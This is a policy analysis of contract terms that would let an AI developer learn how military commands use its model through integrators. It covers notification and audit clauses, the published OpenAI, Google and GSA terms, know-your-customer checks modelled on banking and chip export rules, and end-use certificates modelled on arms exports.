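A private contract cannot override the rules on classified information, so a notification clause has to be useful even when the details are classified. If the integrator must report only "to the extent permitted by law", it can send an empty report, and the developer cannot tell whether nothing happened or everything was classified. A better clause would require the integrator to state how many items it withheld and to show those items to a reviewer with a security clearance. In wartime even the number may be sensitive, in which case the customer could release it later.

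In return, the developer would have to keep what it learns confidential. But if it finds evidence of a crime, the contract should let it report that to an inspector general or a congressional committee through a secure channel.

If the developer always pays for audits, as in GSA's text, a small company may never order one. If the integrator always pays, it will pass the cost on to the military. Commercial software licenses often make the vendor pay unless the audit finds a serious violation, and that seems sensible here too.

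After what happened to Anthropic, a developer would also want protection when it requests information. An integrator can promise not to end or shrink the relationship because of a request, and not to present the request to the customer as a complaint. The Pentagon could agree in advance that a request is not an objection to any operation. A contract would probably not stop a defense secretary from using statutory powers against a supplier, but that signed agreement might help the supplier in court.

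### A model clause in two versions

The table gives illustrative wording for the made-up case. "Customer" means the three commands.

| | Strong version | Version a military customer might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The Integrator shall notify the Developer 30 days before a new command gains access, and within 72 hours of having reason to suspect a breach. | The Integrator shall report each quarter how many commands have access and how many breaches it suspects. |
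| Records | The Integrator shall keep prompts, outputs, user identities and safety settings for 12 months. | The Integrator shall keep for 12 months the records that the Customer's security rules allow. |
| Inspection | A cleared auditor whom the Developer chooses may inspect any record twice a year. | A cleared auditor whom the Customer approves may inspect a sample once a year, on the Customer's premises. |
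| Secrecy | The Integrator shall state how many items it has withheld from the Developer and show them to the auditor. | The auditor shall tell the Developer how many breaches it found, by category, after a security review. |
| Disclosure | The Developer may report suspected crimes to any public body with authority to receive them. | The Developer may report suspected crimes only to the Pentagon's inspector general. |
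| Cost | The Developer pays, unless the auditor finds a breach that the Integrator should have reported. | The Developer pays. |
| Questions | Neither the Integrator nor the Customer shall penalize the Developer for a request under this clause. | A request under this clause is not an objection to any operation. |
| Reach | The Integrator shall not supply a command that has not accepted this clause in writing. | The Integrator shall ask each command to accept this clause and tell the Developer if it refuses. |

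Neither version lets the developer block or delay a use, but the last term of the strong version would let the developer withhold the model from a command that refused to report. The Pentagon would probably see that term as a kind of veto.

Suppose the integrator notices two of the ten breaches that occur each month. Under the strong version, the developer hears about both within days. Under the weaker one, it receives only a quarterly total, in this case six suspected breaches.

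Only an audit can reveal the other 24 breaches that quarter. An auditor who reads 10,000 random prompts from each month has roughly a 10 percent chance of drawing a breach in any given month, but about a 70 percent chance of drawing at least one over a year. The audit would miss most individual breaches, but an integrator that reported none all year would have a substantial chance of being caught, provided the auditor could recognize a breach.

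The weaker version is still worth having because it reveals few secrets and makes reporting routine. Its main weakness is that the customer approves the auditor and reviews the findings, so a command that wanted to hide a breach would have two chances to do it.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published part of its agreement for classified networks on February 28, 2026, the day after signing it. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Intelligence work that involves private information must comply with a list of existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

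After a public backlash, OpenAI announced additions to its Pentagon agreement on March 2. Under them, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, which the Pentagon understands to prohibit deliberately tracking them with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said it had been assured that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement.

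The published terms give OpenAI no right to audit or to be notified. The company relies instead on its technical setup, which it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers and involves cleared employees. If this works as OpenAI describes, it needs a notification clause much less than Anthropic did. But the arrangement depends on OpenAI operating the model. If an intermediary ran a separate copy, as happened with Claude Gov, OpenAI would have no right to information under the published terms.

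It is also unclear how secure the arrangement is. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's safety systems blocked a lawful use, and the answer is unclear from the published text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". A contractual right to see how the models are used would be more secure than visibility that depends on the customer's tolerance.

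An auditor would also have trouble with the wording of the limits. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, on how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might read the March additions. Carson thought they improved on current law if the Pentagon applied them in good faith. But the lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has its narrow FISA meaning, which covers intercepting communications but not analyzing data the government has bought. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could likewise mean only searches that persist over time. Under that reading, they would not cover one of Carson's examples, a single query to find who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day.

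An auditor who found that query in the logs could not tell whether it broke the terms, because the answer would depend on a disputed definition and, given the word "intentionally", on what the analyst intended. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or adding controls that treat such results as "regulated events". Her second suggestion is close to a notification trigger. A contract could require the integrator to report outputs that single out identifiable Americans, without anyone first deciding whether they amounted to surveillance. This would produce many reports about innocent work, so the parties would need to set a threshold.

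Contract terms that only restate the law can still be useful. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but could treat such a violation as a breach of its own contract. That would give a developer a legitimate reason to ask for evidence about possible violations.

### What the released contracts leave unknown

All four developers' 2025 prototype agreements with the Pentagon contain an "information sharing" provision, according to more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon may give the companies test data and briefings on military missions, and the companies in turn advise it on AI. The provision is meant to help the companies build better prototypes, and the reported text does not entitle a developer to learn whether anyone broke its usage policy. But it does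 show that the Pentagon will write contract terms for sharing sensitive information with developers when it sees a benefit.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 includes a section titled "System Oversight" whose text is fully redacted. The title could refer to OpenAI monitoring how the military uses the model, the military monitoring how the model behaves, or both. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the section gives anyone an enforceable right, which records it covers, or whether it applies when a command gets the model through an integrator. The title is consistent with OpenAI's public claims about verification, but it would be equally consistent with the section giving all the oversight to the Pentagon.

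The released Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but that is only weak evidence that the two companies have no oversight rights. OpenAI's section appears in a document on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's documents of that kind when it published its report.

Even an unredacted document may not settle what the parties agreed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one of the released OpenAI documents called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and later called it a non-final version. OpenAI said it had rejected the language. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text, so outsiders cannot check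 whether it includes that language.

The assurance about the NSA raises a similar problem. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Carson doubted that it was in the contract. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so his claim warrants some caution, but OpenAI could answer it by publishing the clause. A merely informal assurance might leave OpenAI with no contractual remedy if the NSA began using its model.

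### Google's classified agreement

Most public information about Google's April 2026 agreement comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters could not verify the report, but a source confirmed to Axios that Google had agreed to "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Hours before the news broke, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter opposing such a deal (The Next Web, *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*).

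In the contract, as quoted by PYMNTS, the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's terms and may not be binding, so an auditor could find such a use and still have no breach to report. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the agreement for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

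The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. That wording rules out an operational veto but not a right to receive reports, though the reported terms do not mention such a right. Google told The Information that the deal amends an existing contract, so any oversight terms may be in the unpublished parts.

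Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. If Google's staff make the adjustments, Google learns a little from each request about what the military wants to do. If an integrator or the customer can change the settings, Google would need a clause requiring notice of each change.

### The federal AI clause

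GSA's clause on large language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026, sets the most detailed reporting duties for government AI so far and is a working example of a notification clause. It applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own acquisition rules and plans a formal rulemaking later. The clause covers GSA's procurements, so it does not apply to the Pentagon's own agreements with developers, but it may apply to military orders placed through GSA contracts.

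Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main deadlines. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model, and must pass on within five business days any news that a provider is retiring a model. It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having actual knowledge of it. It also has 72 hours to report an incident affecting government data, and must then provide daily updates until the incident is resolved and preserve the evidence for 90 days. A change that materially weakens the model's guardrails requires notice within seven days, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

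All of these notices go to the government. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the system must also give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", including an audit trail of any intermediate steps the model works through. A developer gains no matching right to learn how an agency used its model. If anything, the developer will have to supply information, because an integrator may need its help to report changes and security incidents on time.

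A developer could ask the integrator for copies of the notices, which would take little effort. But the notices would cover the contractor's failures to protect data, not what an agency's analysts asked the model to do.

The clause could also get in the way of an audit. It overrides contractors' commercial agreements, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains, and it restricts who may see government data. An integrator that had promised to show prompts to a developer's auditor might therefore need the agency's consent. Logs and metadata could also be restricted, even though the final text excludes them from its definition of "Data Outputs". The clause separately defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals, or supports inferences about, its nonpublic activities. A log showing which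 office used a model, and how often, could easily fit that definition. A developer that wants such logs should get explicit permission in the contract rather than rely on the exclusion.

One drafting change did benefit developers. The first version would have barred AI systems from refusing requests based on a vendor's discretionary policies, but GSA dropped that ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

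In October 2026, the Pentagon issued guidance to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Its template contract language lets the Pentagon notify a contractor in writing of an output that seems to violate the order's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and gives the contractor 15 business days to respond. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that the compliance requirements can extend to subcontractors, so a developer that supplies its model through an integrator may hear about the problem too. Such a notice could tell the developer something about how a command uses its model. But the Pentagon decides when to send one, and the guidance gives it no reason to report a use that broke the developer's terms if the model's answer was accurate and neutral.

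## Making integrators identify their military customers

A contract can oblige an integrator to report each new military user, but the integrator cannot report users it doesn't know about. A know-your-customer duty would make it find out who they are. Banks have had such duties for decades, and the US government now imposes a version on companies that export advanced AI chips. Nobody appears to have proposed one for integrators that supply AI to armed forces, but most of the same steps would apply.

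### How banks check their customers

Egan and Heim (2023) write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an American bank must identify each customer, establish who owns or controls it, assess how risky it is, examine the risky ones more closely, monitor what customers do, and report suspicious activity to the government.

Criminals can hide behind a company that exists only on paper. A bank must therefore identify the company named on the account, anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains.

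Until February 2026, a bank had to repeat this check every time a company opened another account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network now requires it only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the information it has, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for a check, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026). A new signatory might be enough to cast doubt, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* (2026). When its own risk procedures call for a check, the bank can rely on its old information if the customer confirms it is still accurate.

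Between checks, the bank still has to watch for suspicious transactions, which it can do readily because the payments go through its own systems. An integrator may find it harder to monitor a military customer, since the military may hold the logs on a classified network.

### From bank accounts to computing power

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies and other providers of computing power to run similar checks on customers who use enough of it to train the most capable models. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask for a broad statement of purpose. It would also look into anyone the customer sublet the computing power to, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing power used to train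 models such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

They acknowledged that a provider can collect statements of purpose but may struggle to verify them. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell services that technically prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. A provider would have to rely on rougher signs, such as how many hours the chips run and how the customer wants them connected.

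The proposal also mostly covered training models rather than running finished ones, which is what a military command does. A bigger difference is that Egan and Heim wanted companies to tell the government about private customers, whereas a military version would have an integrator tell a private company about the government.

US rules have since moved in that direction, though unevenly. A 2021 executive order had already directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who opens accounts. Commerce proposed detailed rules in 2024 but does not appear to have finalized them.

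Export controls on chips have changed more. Commerce used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It therefore seemed that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries. In May 2025, Commerce told chip suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company would use the chips to train models for customers from China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). When Commerce eased the sale of some Nvidia chips to China in January 2026, it required exporters to describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures for keeping out forbidden remote users (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes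 Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

The rule in force since November 19, 2026 goes further by requiring an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to a large amount of computing power. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers both direct and indirect access.

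To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter is expected to obtain and keep records of the data center's own checks on its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything. A data center that later starts serving such a customer needs new authorization, even if it took no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

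Much like a developer that sells through an integrator, a chip exporter deals with an intermediary, and other people then use its product on machines it does not control. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the rule as an instruction to chip sellers to know their customer's customer.

The Pentagon could fairly reply that the rule protects the United States from foreign adversaries and gives no company a right to ask about American forces. But the rule makes it harder to argue that a supplier has no practical way to learn who an intermediary's customers are.

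### What an integrator would record

A military unit has no shareholders, so the bank's ownership test is of little use. The bank's test of who runs the company is more helpful, because the buyer of the software may not decide how it is used. A program office may pay for the software while a command's analysts use it and a different headquarters sets their tasks. In that case, an integrator that records only the program office misses both the analysts and the headquarters that directs them.

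The developer could write a duty to identify military customers into its contract with the integrator, with a flow-down clause to bind subcontractors. The table shows one way to divide the information.

| | What the integrator records | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Its name and responsible officer | A code that stays the same over time |
| Program office | Who pays, and under which contract | The branch of the armed forces |
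| Tasking | Who sets the unit's work | Whether another body sets it |
| Network | The system and its classification | The classification level |
| Mission | A description of the intended work | A category from an agreed list |
| Subcontractors | Each company with access, and every body it uses the model for | Company names, unless the contract is classified |
| Allied users | Country, unit and authority for sharing | Whether there are any, and the country if the customer agrees |
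| Checks | Evidence, dates and doubts | The date of the last check and whether doubts remain |

The developer mostly needs to notice changes, and it can do that with codes instead of names. If the unit with code 3 moves from logistics to targeting, the developer can ask about the change without knowing which unit it is. But codes give limited protection when there are only three commands, because a well-informed reader could guess which is which. A foreign intelligence service would also want the list. The developer should therefore limit access to a few people, and the parties may need broader categories for the most sensitive users.

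The mission categories should follow the limits in the usage policy. "Intelligence" is too broad, because it covers both the analysis of foreign armies and the mass surveillance of Americans. More useful categories would be work with bulk data about people in the United States and software that passes the model's output to a weapon. Units in those two categories would get closer checks, as risky customers do at banks. Allied users belong on the list because a foreign force acts under its own country's law, which could change what a limit such as "any lawful use" means.

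The integrator could not be certain of every entry, but banking rules do not require certainty. In June 2026, regulators proposed that issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) verify enough information to form a "reasonable belief" that they know who each customer is, according to Mondaq's *Know Your Stablecoin Customer* (2026). The same standard seems reasonable for an integrator.

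Several events should lead to a fresh check:

- A new military body, subcontractor or allied force gains access.
- The model moves to a network with a different classification.
- A unit changes its mission category, or connects the model to a new kind of data or to a weapon.
- The use of a group of accounts departs sharply from its usual pattern.

If none of these happens, the unit could confirm its entry, perhaps every quarter for high-risk units and every year for the rest. The check for a new body should not depend on how many users it has. Egan and Heim recount that after the law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transactions to stay below the limit. Similarly, a rule that applied only from 50 new users could encourage a subcontractor to add 49 to avoid the check.

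Banks report their suspicions to a government body that can investigate. An integrator would report its suspicions to the developer, which can't investigate a military command, so the contract should also let the integrator report them to an inspector general.

### A fourth command gains access

In the made-up case, the integrator has checked the three commands that use the model. The second command hires a subcontractor, whose 20 analysts use the integrator's software and send 10,000 of the million monthly prompts. The subcontractor also works for a fourth command, which the integrator has never dealt with.

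Suppose the subcontractor asks the integrator to create accounts for the fourth command's staff. This would give a new military body access, so the integrator runs a check. The developer receives a new code, a classification level and a mission category before anyone at the fourth command sends a prompt.

The subcontractor could also serve the fourth command without asking for anything. Its analysts would take the command's questions, put them to the model under their existing accounts and send back the answers. A duty to identify only direct users would not reveal the fourth command, because the integrator has already checked everyone who logs in. The proposed stablecoin rule has a similar gap, because an issuer would have to identify the people who deal with it directly but not those who acquire the tokens later.

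The chip rule's approach to indirect access would help. If the subcontractor must name every organization it uses the model for, it would have to break its contract to hide the fourth command. An honest but careless subcontractor would probably mention the new work at its next quarterly confirmation, up to three months late.

The integrator might also notice the extra traffic. If the fourth command's questions add 40,000 prompts a month, total traffic rises by 4 percent, which is easy to miss. But the subcontractor's traffic rises from 10,000 prompts to 50,000, and an integrator that tracks each group of accounts separately should ask why. If the fourth command adds only 1,000 prompts, the integrator probably won't notice.

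All of this assumes that the integrator can see the accounts. If the military creates them and keeps the logs itself, the integrator can only ask the commands who is using the model and record their answers.

Even when the duty works, the developer learns only that a fourth command exists, not whether that command breaks the terms. But knowing this can greatly reduce how much an auditor has to read. Suppose that all ten of the month's breaches are among the subcontractor's 50,000 prompts. An auditor who picks prompts at random from those accounts would need to read about 13,000 for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one breach, compared with about 269,000 when picking from the traffic of all the commands.

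### What the checks might cost

The best evidence on cost comes from a proposal about foreign armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), which the Commerce Department published in July 2024, would have required exporters to find out much more about military customers. A company would have needed a license to send any American product to a "military end user" of China or another arms-embargoed country. Akin Gump's *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed* (2024) gives a toothbrush as an example. Stricter rules would also have applied to many goods for "military-support end users", defined as anyone whose actions or functions support military end uses.

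Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Urges BIS to Scale Back, Clarify Proposed End-User Controls* reports that companies objected strongly. Boeing warned that several exporters could each spend many hours investigating the same customer and reach different conclusions. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that Commerce had not defined "support". University export officers asked how to classify a university where only a handful of its thousands of researchers did military work. SpaceX expected to have to collect certifications from customers and teach them the rules.

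These companies had an interest in lighter regulation, and much of the cost they feared came from the proposal's enormous scope. An integrator sells one kind of product to far fewer customers, most of them part of a single government. The number of customers strongly affects cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but US banks open at least 140 million accounts a year.

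The complaint about vague definitions applies to integrators too. A contractor that maintains the servers has some access to the model but may never send it a prompt, so integrators could disagree about whether to record that contractor. Boeing suggested that the government publish a list of military end users, since it would know better than industry who they are. This would work even better within one country's armed forces. The Pentagon could give the integrator a list of authorized units, classified if necessary, and take responsibility for its accuracy.

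A more worrying objection for a developer is that it might lose business if it acted alone. The law firm Akin warned that some suppliers would stop dealing with government bodies and companies in the United Arab Emirates rather than work out what the new rules allowed. An integrator faced with a long questionnaire from a developer could similarly offer its military customers a competitor's model instead. A requirement that applied to all developers would not put any one of them at a disadvantage.

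More than two years later, Commerce has neither completed nor withdrawn the proposal. Its regulatory agenda listed the rule at the final stage in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A 2026 agenda again lists it as a proposed rule, which Commerce expects to issue within a year (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*). Commerce may be rewriting it, perhaps because of the objections.

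### What a customer's identity leaves out

A know-your-customer duty works best for checking limits on who may use a model. For example, if an integrator's records showed that the NSA had gained access through a subcontractor, OpenAI would know without reading any prompts that someone had broken the assurance it reported about the agency.

Most of the disputed limits concern what the military does with a model, and knowing who the customer is helps much less with those. After the school strike in Minab, Anthropic might have been able to learn from a good register whether the units that planned it had access to Claude. If they had no access, Anthropic could have largely ruled out that they used Claude, but otherwise it would have known little more than before.

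A known customer can also change its tasks overnight. For example, a command may switch from planning relief flights to choosing targets, with the same people, accounts and network. Under the chip rule, a data center needs permission before it makes an otherwise forbidden change of use. A military command would not wait for permission in a crisis, and requiring it to do so would give the developer a veto over its operations. So the integrator would have to update the record after the change, perhaps within a few weeks for the high-risk categories.

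The integrator also has a reason not to check closely who is using the model, since it earns money from every new command. Banks had a similar conflict of interest. From 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reporting. No regulator enforces a private contract, but the contract could require the integrator to pay a fixed amount for each user it should have recorded and didn't. The developer would have to be willing to claim that payment, even though it also earns money from new commands.

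Some programs are so secret that the integrator may not name them to the developer, or even admit they exist. The integrator could list such a program with only a code, a classification level and a mission category. If that still reveals too much, a Pentagon security officer could keep the full register and confirm once a year that it includes every user of the model. The developer would then rely on the customer's word, but a particular official would be answerable if the confirmation were false.

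## Adapting end-use certificates from arms exports

An integrator can record what a military command plans to do with a model, but nobody at the command has to vouch for that description. Governments that export arms make the recipient sign an end-use certificate, certifying how it plans to use the weapons. Nobody appears to have proposed that armed forces sign one for an AI developer, but the idea is worth testing because governments have long used these certificates for weapons and auditors have documented how the system fails.

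### What the recipient promises

The recipient may promise not to re-export the goods, not to pass them to another user, or to respect limits on who uses them, where and how. Bromley (2015) explains in *End-Use Controls* that the exporting state puts these promises in the certificate or the commercial contract, and that they bind the importing company or state. An exporting government that can refuse to license the sale has strong influence over the wording.

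When the US government sells arms directly to another government, the sales agreement includes the buyer's promises about how it will use and protect them. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* lists four. The buyer must use the arms only for their intended purpose, keep them from anyone outside its own government unless the United States consents in writing, protect them about as well as US forces would, and let American officials observe how it uses them. The Pentagon therefore demands from foreign armed forces much the same visibility that it resists giving its own suppliers, though it could fairly argue that a government may ask for things a company may not.

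Small gaps in the wording of an end-use promise can make it hard to enforce. In 2012, hand grenades that Switzerland had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up with armed groups in Syria, after the Emirates had donated them to Jordan. According to Bromley, the Swiss terms at the time of the sale did not mention donations, so it was unclear whether the Emirates had broken them. Switzerland responded by adding a right to inspect on site and requiring a senior government official to sign the certificate, in some cases with a diplomatic note as well.

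The United States had a similar problem with an aircraft that a foreign partner may have used for unauthorized purposes. According to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use.

### Checks before shipment, on delivery and afterwards

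The State Department's Blue Lantern program monitors the arms, technical data and services that companies export under the department's licenses. Officials can check that the buyer exists and the order is genuine before granting a license, then check again before the goods leave and after they arrive.

In fiscal year 2025 the department began checks on more than 390 exports or proposed exports in 82 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases, 27 percent of them with an unfavorable result, down from more than one-third the year before. The most common cause, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that it existed. The department uses a watch list to flag parties for possible checks, so the 27 percent rate probably doesn't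 represent arms exports in general. Most of these findings concern whether the buyer is genuine and cooperative, and they provide little evidence of what anyone did with a weapon.

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program covers government-to-government sales. For ordinary items, American embassy officials have to make only one check a quarter, which they do in the course of other duties. Sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, get "enhanced" monitoring. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) requires the Pentagon, with some exceptions, to certify the buyer's storage site before it transfers such an item. Officials then inspect the site and count the items by serial number every year. Exporters can also monitor the delivery. Bromley describes American shipments to Afghanistan in containers that reported their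 location and any attempted break-in.

The Commerce Department checks goods that have both civilian and military uses. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* puts the number at about 1,500 checks a year and notes that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives a higher figure for fiscal year 2025, with 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 of these took place before Commerce granted a license, which is fewer than one for every 500 of the about 30,500 license applications the bureau handles each year.

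Few countries besides the United States inspect arms after delivery. Switzerland does. Since November 2012, when it grants an export license, it has been able to reserve the right to visit the buyer later and check whether it still has the weapons. Swiss officials made 65 of these inspections in 40 countries between 2012 and the end of 2024, including inspections in six countries in 2024, according to *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a report by Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO).

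A Swiss team that visited Jordan in February 2025 could confirm the presence of just over a third of the weapons Switzerland had sold. Jordan would not let the inspectors see some of the weapons, and they found no trace of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* (2026). The Swiss parliament has since voted to stop requiring buyers to promise in every case that they won't transfer the weapons, which would also end the inspections that depend on that promise. Opponents collected 75,000 signatures to force a popular vote on the change.

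### What inspectors miss

These programs mostly establish who has a weapon. The Pentagon's public description of Golden Sentry refers to verifying that recipients use arms as agreed, but Pentagon officials told auditors they had not designed the program to do that. According to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), it checks whether the recipient still has the equipment and stores it securely. In Guatemala, officials allegedly used Jeeps from the Pentagon to intimidate American diplomats, and these checks would not have detected such misuse. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the program gives reasonable assurance about use. Three years later, the Pentagon was still working with the State Department to set up a study.

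In a letter published by Vote Smart, three senators quoted the Pentagon as calling it "not feasible" to track weapons in combat, because there are too many weapons, too few staff, and no safe way for officials to reach the fighting.

War also makes it harder to track who has the weapons. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the articles in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Noury (2025). Officials also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into action. More staff can help. The Intercept (2025) reports that early reviews in Ukraine found serious gaps, but later ones found a marked improvement after the United States expanded its checks and hired more people.

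Checks achieve little if nobody acts on the results. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations by foreign partners, and the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Of the 105 cases the Pentagon's tracker listed as closed, 73 had no clear finding. GAO examined 12 incidents and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. One official suggested that embassy staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. An integrator with a valuable military customer has a similar reason not to report violations.

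### A certificate for one command

In the made-up case, each of the three commands would sign its own certificate because their tasks differ. The sample certificate below is for the second command, which employs a subcontractor.

| | End-use certificate |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4 of the Model, running as one copy on the network named in the classified annex. |
| User | The Second Command and the subcontractors listed in the annex. |
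| Permitted tasks | Logistics, translation, analysis of foreign armed forces, and drafting plans for a person to review. |
| Prohibited uses | Searching bulk data to single out people in the United States, unless a court order names them. Sending output to a weapon that attacks without a person approving the target. |
| New tasks | The User may begin a task outside this list, other than a prohibited use, but shall amend the certificate within 30 days. |
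| Retransfer | The User shall not sell, lend, donate or copy the Model to another body, or use it to answer that body's questions, until that body has signed its own certificate. |
| Checks | The User shall confirm once a year where each copy is and who has access, and shall let a cleared inspector verify this. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, or when a new version replaces this one. The current copy keeps running after expiry, but the Developer need not supply a new version until the User signs again. |
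| Signatory | The senior officer who sets the User's tasks. "I have authority over the uses described here and have told my staff about these limits." |

The draft's retransfer term is broader than the usual one for weapons because it also covers a subcontractor that submits another command's questions to the model. American arms agreements require the seller's consent to a transfer. A developer with that right could stop a new command from using the model, so the draft requires only that the new command sign first. Even that could delay an urgent operation, so the Pentagon might insist on signing afterwards.

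The list of prohibited uses describes actions instead of relying on disputed words like "surveillance". As a result, it will miss some uses that the developer would object to. It may also forbid harmless ones, such as searching a personnel database for soldiers who are due a vaccination, so the parties would need to agree on exceptions.

The officer who directs the command's work should sign the certificate, not a purchasing official. An inspector general would then have one person to question if the statement turned out to be false. An officer who has to sign is also more likely to ask the staff what they are using the model for, which may be the most useful effect of a certificate between a developer and its own government.

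### Counting copies and following tasks

Inspectors can find out whether a buyer has given missiles away by counting the ones that remain and checking their serial numbers. The same check would not reveal that a buyer had shared a model, because copying a model leaves the original in place, and the copy works just as well. An inspector who found the expected copy on the expected network would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

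This difference matters less when a cloud company runs the model. A command's analysts can use the model through Amazon's service without holding the file, so they have nothing to copy. They could still share their access, which would be the equivalent of giving away a missile, but a list of accounts can partly reveal this. Copying is a much more serious problem if the military or an integrator holds the file, or if a foreign government insists on running the model in its own data center.

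A change of task is harder to detect than a transfer. If a tank built for border defense is sent into a city, people can photograph it there. Officials learned of 12 of the 158 incidents in GAO's study from news reports or social media. Bystanders cannot see an analyst switch from asking a model about fuel deliveries to asking it to rank targets.

Military use of AI can be much easier to check than use of a rifle, however, because software can log every prompt. Anyone allowed to inspect those logs can compare them with the terms of the certificate, but without inspection, oversight depends on the signer keeping their promise.

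Arms makers have also tried to build limits into the product. Some portable missiles stop working when their batteries run out, and other weapons can shut down if they leave a set area. Bromley could not establish whether suppliers had used such limits on the weapons they gave Syrian rebels. A developer could build an expiry date into a model, but the developer would then actually have the kind of "kill switch" that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.

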